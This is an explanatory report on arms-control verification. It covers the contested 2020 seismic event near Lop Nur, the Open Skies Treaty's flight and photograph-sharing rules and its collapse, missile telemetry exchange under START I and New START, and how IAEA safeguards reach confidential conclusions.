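Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the CTBTO first reported nothing suspicious and then, eleven days later, two events. The statements do not strictly contradict each other, because a signal can be too faint to match to a particular cause. But anyone who read only the first would have assumed that the network had recorded nothing at that minute. The Reviewed Event Bulletin's only entry for the region that day was for 10:38, so it would not have corrected that impression. The station belongs to the treaty network, however,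 so signatories could request the recording and examine it.

### Several readings of one recording

On 23 February Yeaw named the station as Makanchi and released a trace of the signal. By then he was calling the event a "probable explosion", a weaker claim than he had made six days earlier. Newsday reports that he based this judgment on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, and that he said the signal did not look like mining.

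NORSAR also detected the signal. The signal's P waves were strong compared with its S waves, which can indicate an explosion. But NORSAR warned that a natural earthquake can look much the same when recorded by only one good station. An earthquake sends out more P waves in some directions than in others, and one station may happen to lie where they are strong. Stations on several sides would reveal the unevenness. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim. Ben Dando, its head of seismology, told Brumfiel that the event could still have been natural (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

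The location had settled the matter in 1997, but it could not do so in 2020. The CTBTO's coordinates put the two events about 60 kilometres apart, and each was roughly 100 kilometres from the site of a known Chinese test in June 1994. If accurate, these coordinates would count against a nuclear test and against any connection between the two events. But they could be badly wrong. An automatic estimate listed in Mykkeltveit (1994), from a much more distant array in Norway, missed the 1994 explosion by about 290 kilometres, even though that explosion was far stronger than the 2020 events.

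The 12-second interval has also produced conflicting explanations. The Berlin research institute SWP treats the first signal as an explosion and the second as the collapse of the cavity around it. An article by Richard Stone in *Science*, quoted in Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?*, says two jolts so close together may also be earthquakes. The seismologist Steven Gibbons examined the trace Yeaw had released. He noted in a post, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, that a signal from a similar direction arrives about ten seconds before the one the Americans had lined up with the first waves of earthquakes. If the later signal is the explosion, the earlier one cannot be the collapse of its cavity. The American account and SWP's both point to a nuclear test, but they appear to identify different parts of the recording as the explosion.

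The estimated size depends heavily on whether there was a cavity. NORSAR calculated 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT without one, and the US State Department about 10 tons. A 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, cited by Liang, found that a cavity can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller in hard rock and up to 70 times smaller in salt. With a cavity, NORSAR's range would be 60 tonnes (3 × 20) to 600 tonnes (15 × 40) in hard rock, and up to 1,050 tonnes (15 × 70) in salt. The type of rock is also disputed. Liang writes that China tested in granite and other rock, while Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, describe the site as built into a salt lake and well suited to decoupling.

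SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) multiplies 10 tons by 20 to 40 and argues that the resulting 200 to 400 tons strongly suggest a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the yield is that large only if China set off the device in a cavity, and the main reason to suspect a cavity is that it would help hide a nuclear test. SWP calls the evidence inconclusive but thinks Germany should take the accusation seriously, partly because China has offered no convincing explanation. According to *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026), China's denial did not mention the two recorded events.

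Satellite photographs have not settled whether the 2020 tremor was a test. Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They drew no conclusion from this, because the site is large and a test in an existing tunnel might leave nothing visible from above.

### Thirty detections and one bulletin entry

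Kitov searched the network's data from 21 to 23 June 2020 for tremors that the official bulletin had missed, covering an area roughly 750 kilometres across that includes Lop Nur. Kitov's program slid recordings of 76 known events along the June 2020 data and measured how closely the shapes matched, whereas the standard software looks for a sudden rise in the strength of shaking. Two events a few kilometres apart produce very similar traces at the same station, so the program can recognise signals too weak to trigger the standard detector. Kitov estimates that this lowers the detection threshold by about a factor of ten.

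The program found 30 events in the three days, 12 of them on 22 June. The bulletin listed only one, the magnitude 3.87 tremor at 10:38. Kitov estimates that the bulletin is complete in this part of Asia only above a magnitude of about 4. An event of magnitude 2.75 is about 18 times weaker than one of magnitude 4, so its absence from the bulletin is weak evidence that it didn't happen.

Detecting a tremor is easier than identifying its cause. Kitov thinks most of the 30 came from open-pit mines and other industry, since 20 of them fell between 6:00 and 15:00. But Kitov does not say whether those are local hours. If they are in universal time, like the bulletin's, the busy period was 14:00 to 23:00 in Beijing, and the case for mining is weaker. No analyst had reviewed the detections. Kitov did not know the exact time of the alleged test and does not match any detection to 09:18. The catalogue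 behind the templates appears to begin in 2003, seven years after China's last acknowledged test, so none of the templates would show how a nuclear explosion at Lop Nur looks at these stations.

Greater sensitivity also causes false alarms, as the low threshold did in the valley. If the thirty events in three days were spread evenly, one would fall within 100 kilometres of any given spot about every two days. In fact they cluster around a few active places, so the rate at Lop Nur may be quite different, but a faint tremor in that region is not suspicious in itself.

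### When the signal is too weak

In 1997 separate teams, one of them Russian, could reproduce the tremor's location to within a few tens of kilometres. That was enough to rule out a test at Novaya Zemlya, even though the teams never fully agreed on the cause. In 2020 Makanchi's faint recording left the location uncertain, so the interpretation depended on the shape of the signal and on what each government already believed about China. Strong events at Lop Nur do not pose the same problem. After a magnitude 4.8 tremor near the site in February 2022, *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that recordings from across Central Asia resembled past earthquakes more than past nuclear tests.

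Because other countries had the 2020 recording, NORSAR could check the American claim and show how uncertain it was. But re-analysis cannot recover a signal that the sensor did not pick up. Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether the United States had any evidence beyond the seismic readings. If it has, other countries can only decide whether to trust it, and the Kara Sea affair gives them some reason for caution.

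Another sensor close to Lop Nur would probably have helped more than another analysis of the same data. Yeaw said China had refused to allow seismic stations as near to Lop Nur as those the United States accepts near its site in Nevada. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (2026) adds that China has restricted the data that the network's stations on its territory send to Vienna. If the treaty had been in force, an on-site inspection might have settled the matter in 2020, but any traces have now had more than six years to fade.

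### Talks since the accusation

On 1 May 2026 France, Britain and the United States proposed talks among the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty on ways to detect nuclear tests of any size. American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* in September that Washington had been quietly discussing the 2020 event and China's growing arsenal with Beijing. According to a summary of the newspaper's report by the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva, the two sides met on the margins of gatherings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. China denied the accusation at those meetings too. The talks covered reducing risks and new ways to verify, not an arms control agreement, and the two countries planned another round for October.

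*US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported on 6 October that the Trump administration was pushing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. CNN reported that China had proposed mutual visits to weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied it three days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Officials from the five powers also met in New York that week and have not published any result. At a public event there on 8 October, Yeaw repeated the charge against China and argued that the treaty's monitoring cannot verify a ban that covers explosions of every size.

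On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to learn how to detect decoupled explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). The Energy Department plans to use the measurements to refine its detection algorithms. The measurements may also make American analysts more confident about what Makanchi recorded in 2020, but analysts in Norway or China would need the same data to judge whether that confidence was justified.

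## The Open Skies Treaty: shared aerial photographs

Under the Open Skies Treaty, a country that photographs another from the air must give copies of the photographs to any member that asks. Like the test ban, the treaty offers all its members the same raw data, but it has no central office to process the photographs or list what they show. President Eisenhower proposed such flights in 1955, and Moscow rejected them as spying. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, NATO members and countries from the former Warsaw Pact signed the treaty in March 1992, and it took effect in January 2002. It had 34 members before the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

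### One flight over Russia

Article III of the *Treaty on Open Skies* gives each state a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept in a year, and an active quota, the number it may make. A state's active quota cannot exceed its passive quota. The passive quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for Germany and 2 for Portugal. Nearly every member wanted to fly over Russia, so the negotiators had to ration those flights. Germany's initial share was three.

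Article VI requires Germany to give Russia at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival and to tell all the other members at the same time. Russia then has 24 hours to reply, and may insist on supplying the aircraft. *Open Skies* (Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues, 2004) reports that the Soviet military wanted this right because it feared that foreign aircraft would carry hidden sensors. The Americans and others insisted in return that any aircraft the host supplied must carry every permitted sensor, working at the full resolution the treaty allows.

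If Germany brings its own aircraft, Russian inspectors first check the covers over the camera openings. The crew can remove these only from outside, so it cannot take pictures on the way in. The inspectors may then examine the aircraft and its sensors. Germany submits a mission plan giving the route and height. The route may include any point in Russia, even closed military areas. Russia has four hours to accept the plan or propose changes, but the changes may not put any place out of reach. The flight starts at least 24 hours after Germany submits the plan and must end within 96 hours of the aircraft's arrival. Russia has at least four days' warning of the flight, but may have only one day's warning of the route. Dunay and colleagues think one day is enough to hide movable equipment, though they think the flight retains some surprise.

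Two Russian monitors and an interpreter may travel on board, plus one more monitor for each station from which the crew operates a sensor. The aircraft may not circle over a single point or transmit images during the flight. The ban on transmission is meant to stop anyone from using the images to aim an immediate attack.

Article IX sets the rules for handling the film. The crew seals each roll in the presence of both sides. A laboratory arranged by Germany must develop it within ten days, and one arranged by Russia within three. Whichever state does the work must let two officials from the other watch the unsealing and every step of processing and copying. Each roll carries a test strip with 21 shades of grey, which shows whether the laboratory has spoiled the pictures. If there is only one negative, Germany keeps it and Russia receives a copy made directly from it. If two identical cameras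 produced two negatives, Russia picks one and Germany keeps the other. Germany cannot prepare a doctored roll for Russia, because it does not know which one Russia will pick.

Both states sign a mission report that gives the route, the times and roughly how much data each sensor collected. Germany sends it to every member within seven days, and any member can then order copies of all or part of the material at its own expense. For radar, the state that did not supply the aircraft may choose either the finished image or the raw data from which software builds it. This choice has had little practical effect because, as Graef notes in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, members were still using only photographic and video cameras in 2021.

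### How sharp a picture may be

Article IV limits photographic and video cameras to a ground resolution of 30 centimetres, infrared scanners to 50 centimetres and radar to 3 metres. The treaty defines resolution as the smallest distance between two objects that an observer can tell apart. The Open Skies Consultative Commission, in which all members sit, later adopted a different measure. Dunay and colleagues explain that 30 centimetres in this measure is the width of one picture element. Two objects have to be about 60 centimetres apart to appear separate, because one element has to show the object and the next the gap. Observers can tell a tank from a truck in such a picture, but they cannot see sensitive details of electronic equipment.

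Resolution also depends on height. A camera that just meets the limit at 3,000 metres would record details half as large at 1,500 metres, which would break the rule. Each camera therefore has a minimum height, and if bad weather forces the aircraft below it, the observed state can prohibit the camera's use. If the observed state makes the aircraft fly at twice the minimum height, the smallest visible detail doubles in size.

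Before a type of aircraft can make observation flights, it and its sensors must pass a certification in which every member may take part. The sensors must be commercially available to all members. If a member later suspects that a camera is better than the certified one, it can request a demonstration flight over a calibration target, a ground pattern used to measure how fine a detail the camera records. Aircraft from sixteen states passed certification after the treaty took effect. Certification gives both sides reason to trust the camera before it takes any pictures, and it lets the host know in advance the most that any flight could reveal.

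The treaty permits fewer kinds of sensor than NATO first wanted. In 1990 NATO members proposed several kinds of camera and scanner, as well as equipment for sampling the air and measuring gravity and magnetism. The Soviet Union would accept only photographic cameras and a radar with a resolution of 10 metres. But it also insisted from the start on equal access to the results, a proposal that some other delegations received coolly.

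### The advantage of a common picture

Spy satellites can take sharper photographs, but a government that publishes one reveals something about how good its satellites are, and the state it accuses can call the photograph a forgery. The accused state would find it hard to say that about an Open Skies photograph, because its own officers were on the aircraft, its officials signed the mission report, and it has its own copy. The two governments can still argue about what the vehicles in the photograph are doing, but hardly about whether they were there.

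Third countries can examine the same picture without relying on either side. This mattered because most members had no observation satellites. The Congressional Research Service quotes the former secretary of state George Shultz as calling Open Skies their only way to ease security concerns with timely overhead images. The Moscow Times (2021) reports that two researchers in Hamburg, Graef and Kütt, warned for this reason that the American withdrawal would be an important loss for NATO allies in Europe. Photographs are also easier to use than the test ban's seismograms and xenon readings, since an ordinary image analyst can work from the film.

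Governments can show the pictures to one another, but the treaty does not make them public. Only state agencies have access, and only for the treaty's purposes. The treaty also does not produce a common verdict. The Consultative Commission may discuss whether a member is complying, but it decides by consensus, so an accused state can block any finding against it.

Commercial satellites have since weakened the case for the flights. In 2004 the best had a resolution of about 60 centimetres, compared with the treaty's limit of 30. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) puts the best commercial images at 25 centimetres. Any government can buy such images and share them. But the photographed state has no crew aboard the satellite and no original of its own, so it can more easily dispute where an image came from.

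### What the flights were used for

Members made nearly 400 trial flights before the treaty took effect, over sites including the White House and Russian missile silos. One trial flight over Frankfurt airport stopped all other traffic there for about an hour and a half. The Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* dates the first official flight, by Russia, to August 2002 and the 500th to 2008. By October 2019 the total had reached 1,500, an average of about 87 a year. The United States had flown over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia had flown over the United States.

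One early purpose of Open Skies flights was to observe what other inspectors could not see. Before signing the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, the Soviet Union moved some 57,300 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces east, out of the area that treaty covered. Open Skies flights could reach this equipment because they cover all of a member's territory. Dunay and colleagues wrote in 2004 that Open Skies pictures had already helped to verify several arms control agreements.

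In 2014 Ukraine invited extra flights over its territory, which helped to monitor activity along its border with Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such flights are useful to a threatened country because it can request them without its neighbour's consent, and other states can supply the pictures. The flights did not prevent the war, and it is hard to find a case in which the pictures changed a government's mind. The flight totals show that members valued the right to look, but they are little evidence of what members learned.

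### Digital cameras and restricted areas

During the negotiations Russia objected to digital cameras because its technology was behind the West's. It later became the first member to use them, on an An-30 aircraft certified in 2014. In 2016 it asked to fit them to its Tu-154 as well, and some Americans objected that this would let Russia collect more precise intelligence. Supporters replied that everyone would soon use digital cameras and that all members could buy the pictures anyway. On 28 June 2016 the United States authorised a flight over its territory by a Russian jet with the new equipment.

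The argument resumed in 2018, when the United States blocked approval of new Russian cameras, then reversed its decision later that year. Some American military and intelligence officials had warned that better cameras might make up for weaknesses in Russia's satellites. Others answered that the cameras stayed within the treaty's limit and recorded less detail than commercial satellites. Certification could determine whether the cameras exceeded that limit, but not whether permitted pictures would help Russia more than they helped the United States.

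The Congressional Research Service attributes the delay in that year's flights to the American block. BITS (2018), a Berlin research centre, instead stresses Georgia's refusal to support any distribution of quotas that included a Russian flight over Georgian territory. Both disputes may have contributed. New cameras and the yearly distribution of flights each required consensus, so any member could delay either.

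The United States also complained that Russia was closing parts of its territory. Russia limited the distance of flights over Kaliningrad, its region between Poland and Lithuania, and restricted flights over Moscow and Chechnya. It also refused flights within 10 kilometres of its border with the Georgian regions of South Ossetia and Abkhazia. The treaty bars flights within 10 kilometres of the border of any non-member state, and Russia has recognised the two regions as independent states since 2008. Georgia and most other members regard them as part of Georgia, which belongs to the treaty, so in these members' view the rule did not apply.

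Russia denied breaking the treaty and, according to The Fulcrum, an American news site, argued that Washington was presenting normal operational decisions as violations. The United States responded by limiting the length of flights over Hawaii and ending Russia's access to two air force bases it had used for its missions. The members resolved some of the complaints in the commission. A host that forbids a flight has to explain why in writing to every member, but the members get no photographs to study.

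### Passing pictures to a state that has left

In May 2020 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russian violations. European allies urged him to stay, but American membership ended on 22 November. Ten days earlier, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, had asked the remaining members for written, legally binding promises to let Russia fly over all their territory, including American bases, and not to pass pictures of Russia to the United States.

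After the United States left the treaty, Russia could no longer fly over it, but US allies could still fly over Russia. President Putin said in December that this would "make everything available to our US partners". The Russian foreign ministry, as quoted by Interfax (2021), argued that the US departure had upset the balance of interests on which the treaty rested.

The other members replied that they had already made both commitments by joining. Article IX makes the pictures available to members and allows their use only for the treaty's purposes, and a 2002 decision of the commission classes them as sensitive information that members must protect. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) reports that these states supported better data security in principle but thought Moscow was looking for a chance to criticise them unfairly. Graef, in *The Skies are Closing In*, takes Russia's worry more seriously.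 Neither the treaty nor the decision expressly forbids giving the pictures to a non-member, and no technical measure can fully prevent it. Poland had also allegedly refused part of a Russian flight over an American missile defence site, although Russia later completed the flight.

On 11 December Russia proposed an explicit ban on such transfers, and the members agreed to discuss it at a commission meeting on 25 January. But on 22 December the Russian foreign ministry demanded that they accept the draft in legally binding form before 1 January. Sixteen European states refused on 30 December and offered a special session of the commission instead. On 15 January 2021 Russia announced that it would begin to withdraw.

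Moscow can hardly have expected so many governments to accept new legal obligations in ten days over Christmas. Russia had also stopped its own flights and imposed quarantine rules that made foreign ones practically impossible. Yet it had spent heavily on new aircraft and cameras, used almost all its permitted flights in recent years and planned to redirect its flights over the United States to Europe in 2021. Graef's explanation is that sceptics in the leadership, apparently including Putin, cared more about the conflict with Washington than about building confidence with Europe. Russian officials kept saying they would reconsider if the United States rejoined the treaty. The Biden administration told them on 27 May 2021 that it would not, and Russia left on 18 December.

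The pictures were probably not worth the quarrel, since the United States had better ones from its satellites. Russia had a stronger complaint about reciprocity, because the treaty rested on each side being able to look at the other. But nobody could have checked the promise Russia wanted, that the remaining members would not share their pictures with the United States. A digital signature shows that a picture is genuine but not who has seen it. Members could trace a leak by putting a different hidden mark in each copy, but only if the leaked picture came to light, and an intelligence service would have no reason to publish it. The treaty's withdrawal clause, Article XV, requires six months' notice and a conference but does not oblige a departing state to return or destroy the pictures it already has.

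### The treaty without Russia and the United States

The treaty remains in force with 32 members, but it no longer allows flights over the two countries that left. Graef estimates that almost a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus. NATO members do not fly over one another, so few of the remaining countries interest them. At the end of 2021 the members had not agreed on quotas for 2022, and Belarus planned neither to make nor to receive flights that year. Only eight states had certified aircraft with sensors, and one of them, Bulgaria, had stopped flying.

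Katarina Kertysova of the European Leadership Network argued in July 2021 for preserving the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Members Discuss Open Skies Treaty After Russia Withdraws*. She saw continuing value in flights over Ukraine, Georgia and Bosnia and Herzegovina, and in extra flights like those of 2014. Others have proposed using the aircraft to monitor the environment. In July 2021, Germany sent its new Open Skies aircraft to photograph flood damage in the west of the country, which did not require a treaty.

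## Missile test telemetry under START and New START

A recording of a missile test is harder to interpret than an aerial photograph, because it is a string of ones and zeros that hardly anyone except the test's engineers can decipher. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed in START I, their 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, to exchange the recordings together with the information needed to interpret them. Russia inherited the Soviet obligations, and the treaty ran until December 2009. New START, which took effect in 2011, kept only a small part of the exchange.

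### What a missile radios to the ground

A test missile rarely survives its flight, so it measures its own performance and radios the results to the ground as it flies. These transmissions are called telemetry, and a rival with a well-placed antenna can record them too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, telemetry shows how long the fuel burned, how much weight the missile can carry and how often it manoeuvred to release a reentry vehicle, the shell that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. The weight a missile can carry, called its throw-weight, includes the reentry vehicles, any decoys and the dispenser that releases them one at a time.

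Much of this follows from acceleration, which equals the engine's thrust divided by the mass it pushes. Suppose the last rocket stage burns 6,000 kilograms of fuel at constant thrust and, ignoring gravity, its acceleration rises from 10 to 30 metres per second squared. The acceleration has tripled, so the mass must have fallen to a third, from 9,000 kilograms to 3,000. If the empty stage weighs 1,000 kilograms, the throw-weight is the remaining 2,000.

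Releases show up in the same way. A dispenser that weighs 1,000 kilograms with its load and accelerates at 1 metre per second squared will accelerate at 1.25 metres per second squared after it releases a 200-kilogram reentry vehicle.

### The limits on encryption

The 1979 SALT II treaty prohibited each country from withholding telemetry when this would impede verification. But it did not specify which measurements verification required, so the country conducting the test decided what to encrypt.

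START I removed most of that discretion. Article X of the treaty, as published in the US State Department's *START Treaty*, required a country testing a missile to take measurements on board and broadcast all of them. The country was not allowed to encrypt or jam the signal, beam it so narrowly that only its own stations could receive it, or store the data in a capsule for later recovery ("encapsulation").

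As an exception, each country could encrypt or encapsulate some data on up to eleven flight tests a year, and a test that used both methods counted twice. Encryption was allowed only for missile types no longer in service and for two tests a year of one current type. It could cover only data from the front section after that section had separated from the rest of the missile. Encapsulation was mainly for the part of reentry when hot, electrically charged gas around the reentry vehicle blocks radio signals.

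The treaty also prohibited the countries from sending data about the rocket stages or the dispenser through a reentry vehicle's transmitter. According to the US government's analysis of the treaty, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, this rule was meant to stop a country from hiding those data in a signal that it was sometimes allowed to encrypt and never had to explain.

### Why a recording needs a key

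Even an unencrypted signal can be unreadable to an analyst who does not know how the data are encoded. The eight digits 11110110 represent 246 as an ordinary binary number, −10 under a common convention for negative numbers, and 111 if the transmitter sends the digit in the lowest-value place first. The analyst also needs to know what the number measures and in what units, for example acceleration in steps of a fifth of a metre per second squared.

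START I therefore required a key, called interpretive data. Under the US State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, the tester had to state the number of bits per word, words per frame and frames sent per second. It also had to give the position of every measurement in the frame, the order of the digits, the convention for negative numbers and any compression or error-correcting codes.

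The negotiators deliberately left this key incomplete. The tester had to name a measurement and supply the formula for converting it to physical units only if the other side needed it to calculate the missile's acceleration, the times when its stages and dispenser separated, or the times when it released reentry vehicles. Other measurements needed only a label, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, also on the Federation's site. A recipient might see that item 57 rose steadily through the flight without learning whether it was a temperature or a voltage. Data from the reentry vehicles had no key at all, presumably to keep warhead designs secret.

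The tester had 65 days after a flight, originally 50, to hand over the tapes, a summary of each tape, the key and a profile of the missile's acceleration. The tester calculated the profile from measurements made on board and on the ground. It had to give at least five values a second, normally with a precision better than a tenth of a metre per second squared. This precision is fine enough to show the release in the dispenser example, which changes the acceleration by a quarter of a metre per second squared. The US State Department's *Annex 2 to the Telemetry Protocol* required the profile to continue for at least ten seconds after the last release, unless the missile went out of control first.

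Each country also needed equipment that could play the other's tapes. Under the US State Department's *Annex 1 to the Telemetry Protocol*, each gave the other playback equipment and sent a team of up to 17 people to install it at a site the recipient chose. Russia supplied magnetic tape recorders and a unit for turning the recorded signal back into data. The American equipment included a Panasonic video recorder. The supplier paid for the equipment and its installation, and could provide the manuals in its own language.

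### Two analyses of one flight

Each government then analysed the tapes for itself. An American analyst with a Russian tape could calculate the throw-weight, count the releases and check whether Russia was declaring the missile correctly.

The results mattered because START I limited each country to 3,600 tonnes of throw-weight and 4,900 warheads on its deployed missiles. The treaty generally counted a new type of missile as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles it had released in any one test. This number included simulated releases, in which the missile went through the steps of a release without releasing anything.

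Another rule made it harder to test a large missile with few warheads and add more later. A new missile with several warheads and a front section of existing design had to be counted as carrying at least as many warheads as 40 per cent of its throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it, rounded down. A missile with a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms and a lightest reentry vehicle of 300 kilograms would therefore count as carrying at least five warheads (1,600 ÷ 300 = 5.3), even if it had never released more than three. The US State Department's *Throw-Weight Protocol* also required that tests of a new land-based missile demonstrate at least the throw-weight that calculations showed it could carry 11,000 kilometres. The other side needed good acceleration data to repeat that calculation.

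The protocol did not require digital signatures like those on test-ban data, but each country could compare the tapes with whatever its own ships, aircraft and ground stations had recorded during the flight. According to the American analysis, the rules on encapsulation were partly meant to allow this comparison. Where possible, a reentry vehicle carrying a sealed recorder had to broadcast the measurements it made before and after the radio blackout, so that the other country could check at least part of the tape against its own recording.

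The same stations could help expose a false key. If the tester supplied a formula that made every acceleration look a tenth too small, an analyst who added up the accelerations over the flight would get a speed roughly a tenth too low. A radar tracking the missile would show it moving faster.

Monitoring stations could not recover measurements that the tester had never made. START I let the tester choose what to measure, and if it had no relevant measurements, it could base the acceleration profile on its engineers' estimates. According to the American analysis, this was unlikely. A country that tests a missile wants to know how it accelerated, so verification could rely to some extent on the tester's own interest in the data.

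### New START's narrower exchange

Russia strongly resisted another telemetry exchange when the two countries negotiated New START. It argued that the burden was unequal because it was developing new missiles while the United States only occasionally tested old ones. The compromise contained no general ban on encryption. It provided for the exchange of telemetry from an equal number of launches on each side, up to five a year. In every annual *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* from 2012 to 2019, the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission set the number at one land- or submarine-based missile launch per side.

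New START's telemetry annex let each country encrypt or otherwise conceal the telemetry from any launch it did not intend to offer for exchange. A country could therefore decide before a launch that the other would never see the data. The exchange was also slower than under START. The commission did not agree on how many 2015 launches the exchange would cover until 19 April 2016, and the countries then had 60 days to hand over the data. Data from a launch in January 2015 could have arrived more than 16 months after the flight.

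The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012) set out how each country would demonstrate its recordings and playback machines to the other. A second agreement, signed the same day, fixed how much of each flight's recording they would share, from the ignition of the first stage to the command that separates the dispenser from the last stage. The shared recording stopped before the dispenser released any warheads, so nobody could use it to count them.

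The key also covered less than it had under START I. The annex did not require an acceleration profile or formulas for calculating acceleration, and under the second agreement the tester had to identify only the data needed to find the separation command. An experienced analyst could probably have recognised the acceleration readings by their pattern, but the tester did not have to point them out. The recipient still learned the layout of the frame and the codes, and the tester could no longer refer the recipient to the key for an earlier flight, as START I had allowed.

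New START could work with so little telemetry because its limits did not depend on it. The treaty capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads but set no limit on throw-weight. It counted the reentry vehicles actually on each missile, whereas START I had used test results to set the number for a new type. Each country declared its numbers, and inspectors chose one missile at a base and counted the reentry vehicles on it. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the host could cover the reentry vehicles to protect sensitive information as long as inspectors could see how many there were. US defence secretary Robert Gates said at the time that the United States did not need Russian telemetry to verify the treaty.

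Some Americans still regretted the change. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* quotes John Bolton, a former under secretary of state, who counted telemetry exchanges among the important requirements the United States had lost. Before the treaty was complete, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation had argued that intelligence agencies would probably like to keep the exchange but might not need it for verification. These views are compatible. A government can learn a great deal about a rival's missiles from telemetry, and Congressional Research Service analysts suggest that this knowledge may have prevented worst-case assessments. But much of this knowledge concerns things New START did not limit, which made it harder to justify asking Russia for more telemetry.

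### Control of the key

Under both treaties, the monitored state chose what to measure and how to encode the results, and only it knew for certain what every number meant. It also wrote the key that others needed to interpret the data. If an agreement had required raw data without mentioning the key, the state could have complied by handing over tapes that nobody else could read.

The negotiators therefore specified the key item by item. Under START I, a country that received an incomplete or unreadable tape could complain, and the tester eventually had 45 days to explain the problem or send a new copy. New START also allowed complaints about the key. A country that changed its recording format but not its playback equipment also had to supply a test recording in advance, so that the recipient could check whether the new description was good enough.

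These rules help against an incomplete key. A complete but false key is harder to detect, because the recipient needs independent evidence, such as a radar track, to compare with the decoded data. Such evidence is available for missiles because others can watch them fly. Records of AI workloads also need the right software to read, but they describe events inside a closed building, which outsiders can't watch in the same way.

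### Suspension and expiry

On 28 February 2023 Russia notified the United States that it was suspending New START, a step Washington considered legally invalid. Russia stopped sending treaty data and notifications the same day, according to the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). The United States began withholding its data updates on 1 March and its notifications on 1 June.

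New START made each year's telemetry exchange depend on a new agreement in the Bilateral Consultative Commission. Russia was able to stop the 2024 exchange by refusing to meet, without falsifying a tape or withholding a key.

The loss of declarations and inspections was more serious for verification. The State Department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024, but thought Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it slightly at times. American satellites and other national means could not determine the number of warheads on their own.

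Russia had earlier accepted a five-year extension sought by the Biden administration, which kept New START in force until it expired on 5 February 2026. Since then no treaty has required either country to share its telemetry. Each can still record the other's test broadcasts, but the testing country is free to encrypt them and need not explain what they mean.

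## Nuclear and chemical inspectorates that draw one conclusion

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gathers measurements at nuclear plants, keeps them confidential, analyses them centrally and tells its member states its conclusions. Telemetry, seismograms and aerial photographs, by contrast, went to governments that did their own analysis. Almost all governments have accepted the IAEA's arrangement, including those that insist on judging nuclear tests for themselves. The IAEA reports that 191 states had agreements with it in force by 30 June 2025.

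Most of these states belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires countries without nuclear weapons to let the agency check that they do not divert nuclear material to bombs. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the agency's 1972 model agreement for these checks, known as safeguards.

### From a plant's books to a conclusion

A country under safeguards keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium and reports them to the agency. Inspectors audit the accounts, measure the material, and leave cameras and seals to show whether anyone moved it between visits.

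Suppose a plutonium plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms, receives 600 and ships 580. It should end the year with 1,020, so if the final measurement is 1,014, 6 kilograms are unaccounted for. The model agreement requires the agency to state this figure with its limits of accuracy. If the limits are plus or minus 10 kilograms, the gap may be ordinary measurement error. Even a gap of zero would prove little, because the agency estimates that 8 kilograms of plutonium may be enough for a bomb, and a theft of that size could be smaller than the measurement error. The cameras and seals help to rule out such a theft.

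The agency sends this statement to the monitored state. Other governments get a conclusion about the country as a whole, without the margins of error behind it. Analysts reach that conclusion by comparing the state's declarations with the agency's inspection results and with a third stream of information. This stream, described in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), includes news reports, scientific articles and whatever states choose to tell the agency about one another. A government can therefore contribute intelligence to the analysis, but it cannot see what other governments have contributed.

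The strength of the conclusion depends on the inspectors' access. If a country has accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places at shorter notice, the agency may conclude that all the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Otherwise, the conclusion covers only the material the country declared. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, reported in June 2026 that the agency had drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others.

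### What other members may see

Under the model agreement, the agency may not share what it learns with any state, organisation or person, with limited exceptions. It may give specific information to its 35-state Board of Governors and to staff who need it, but only as far as the work requires. It may also publish summary information about the nuclear material it monitors if the Board approves and the countries concerned agree. Even the yearly safeguards report is mostly confidential. In the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), the director general asked the Board to release only the opening statement, the background to it and a summary.

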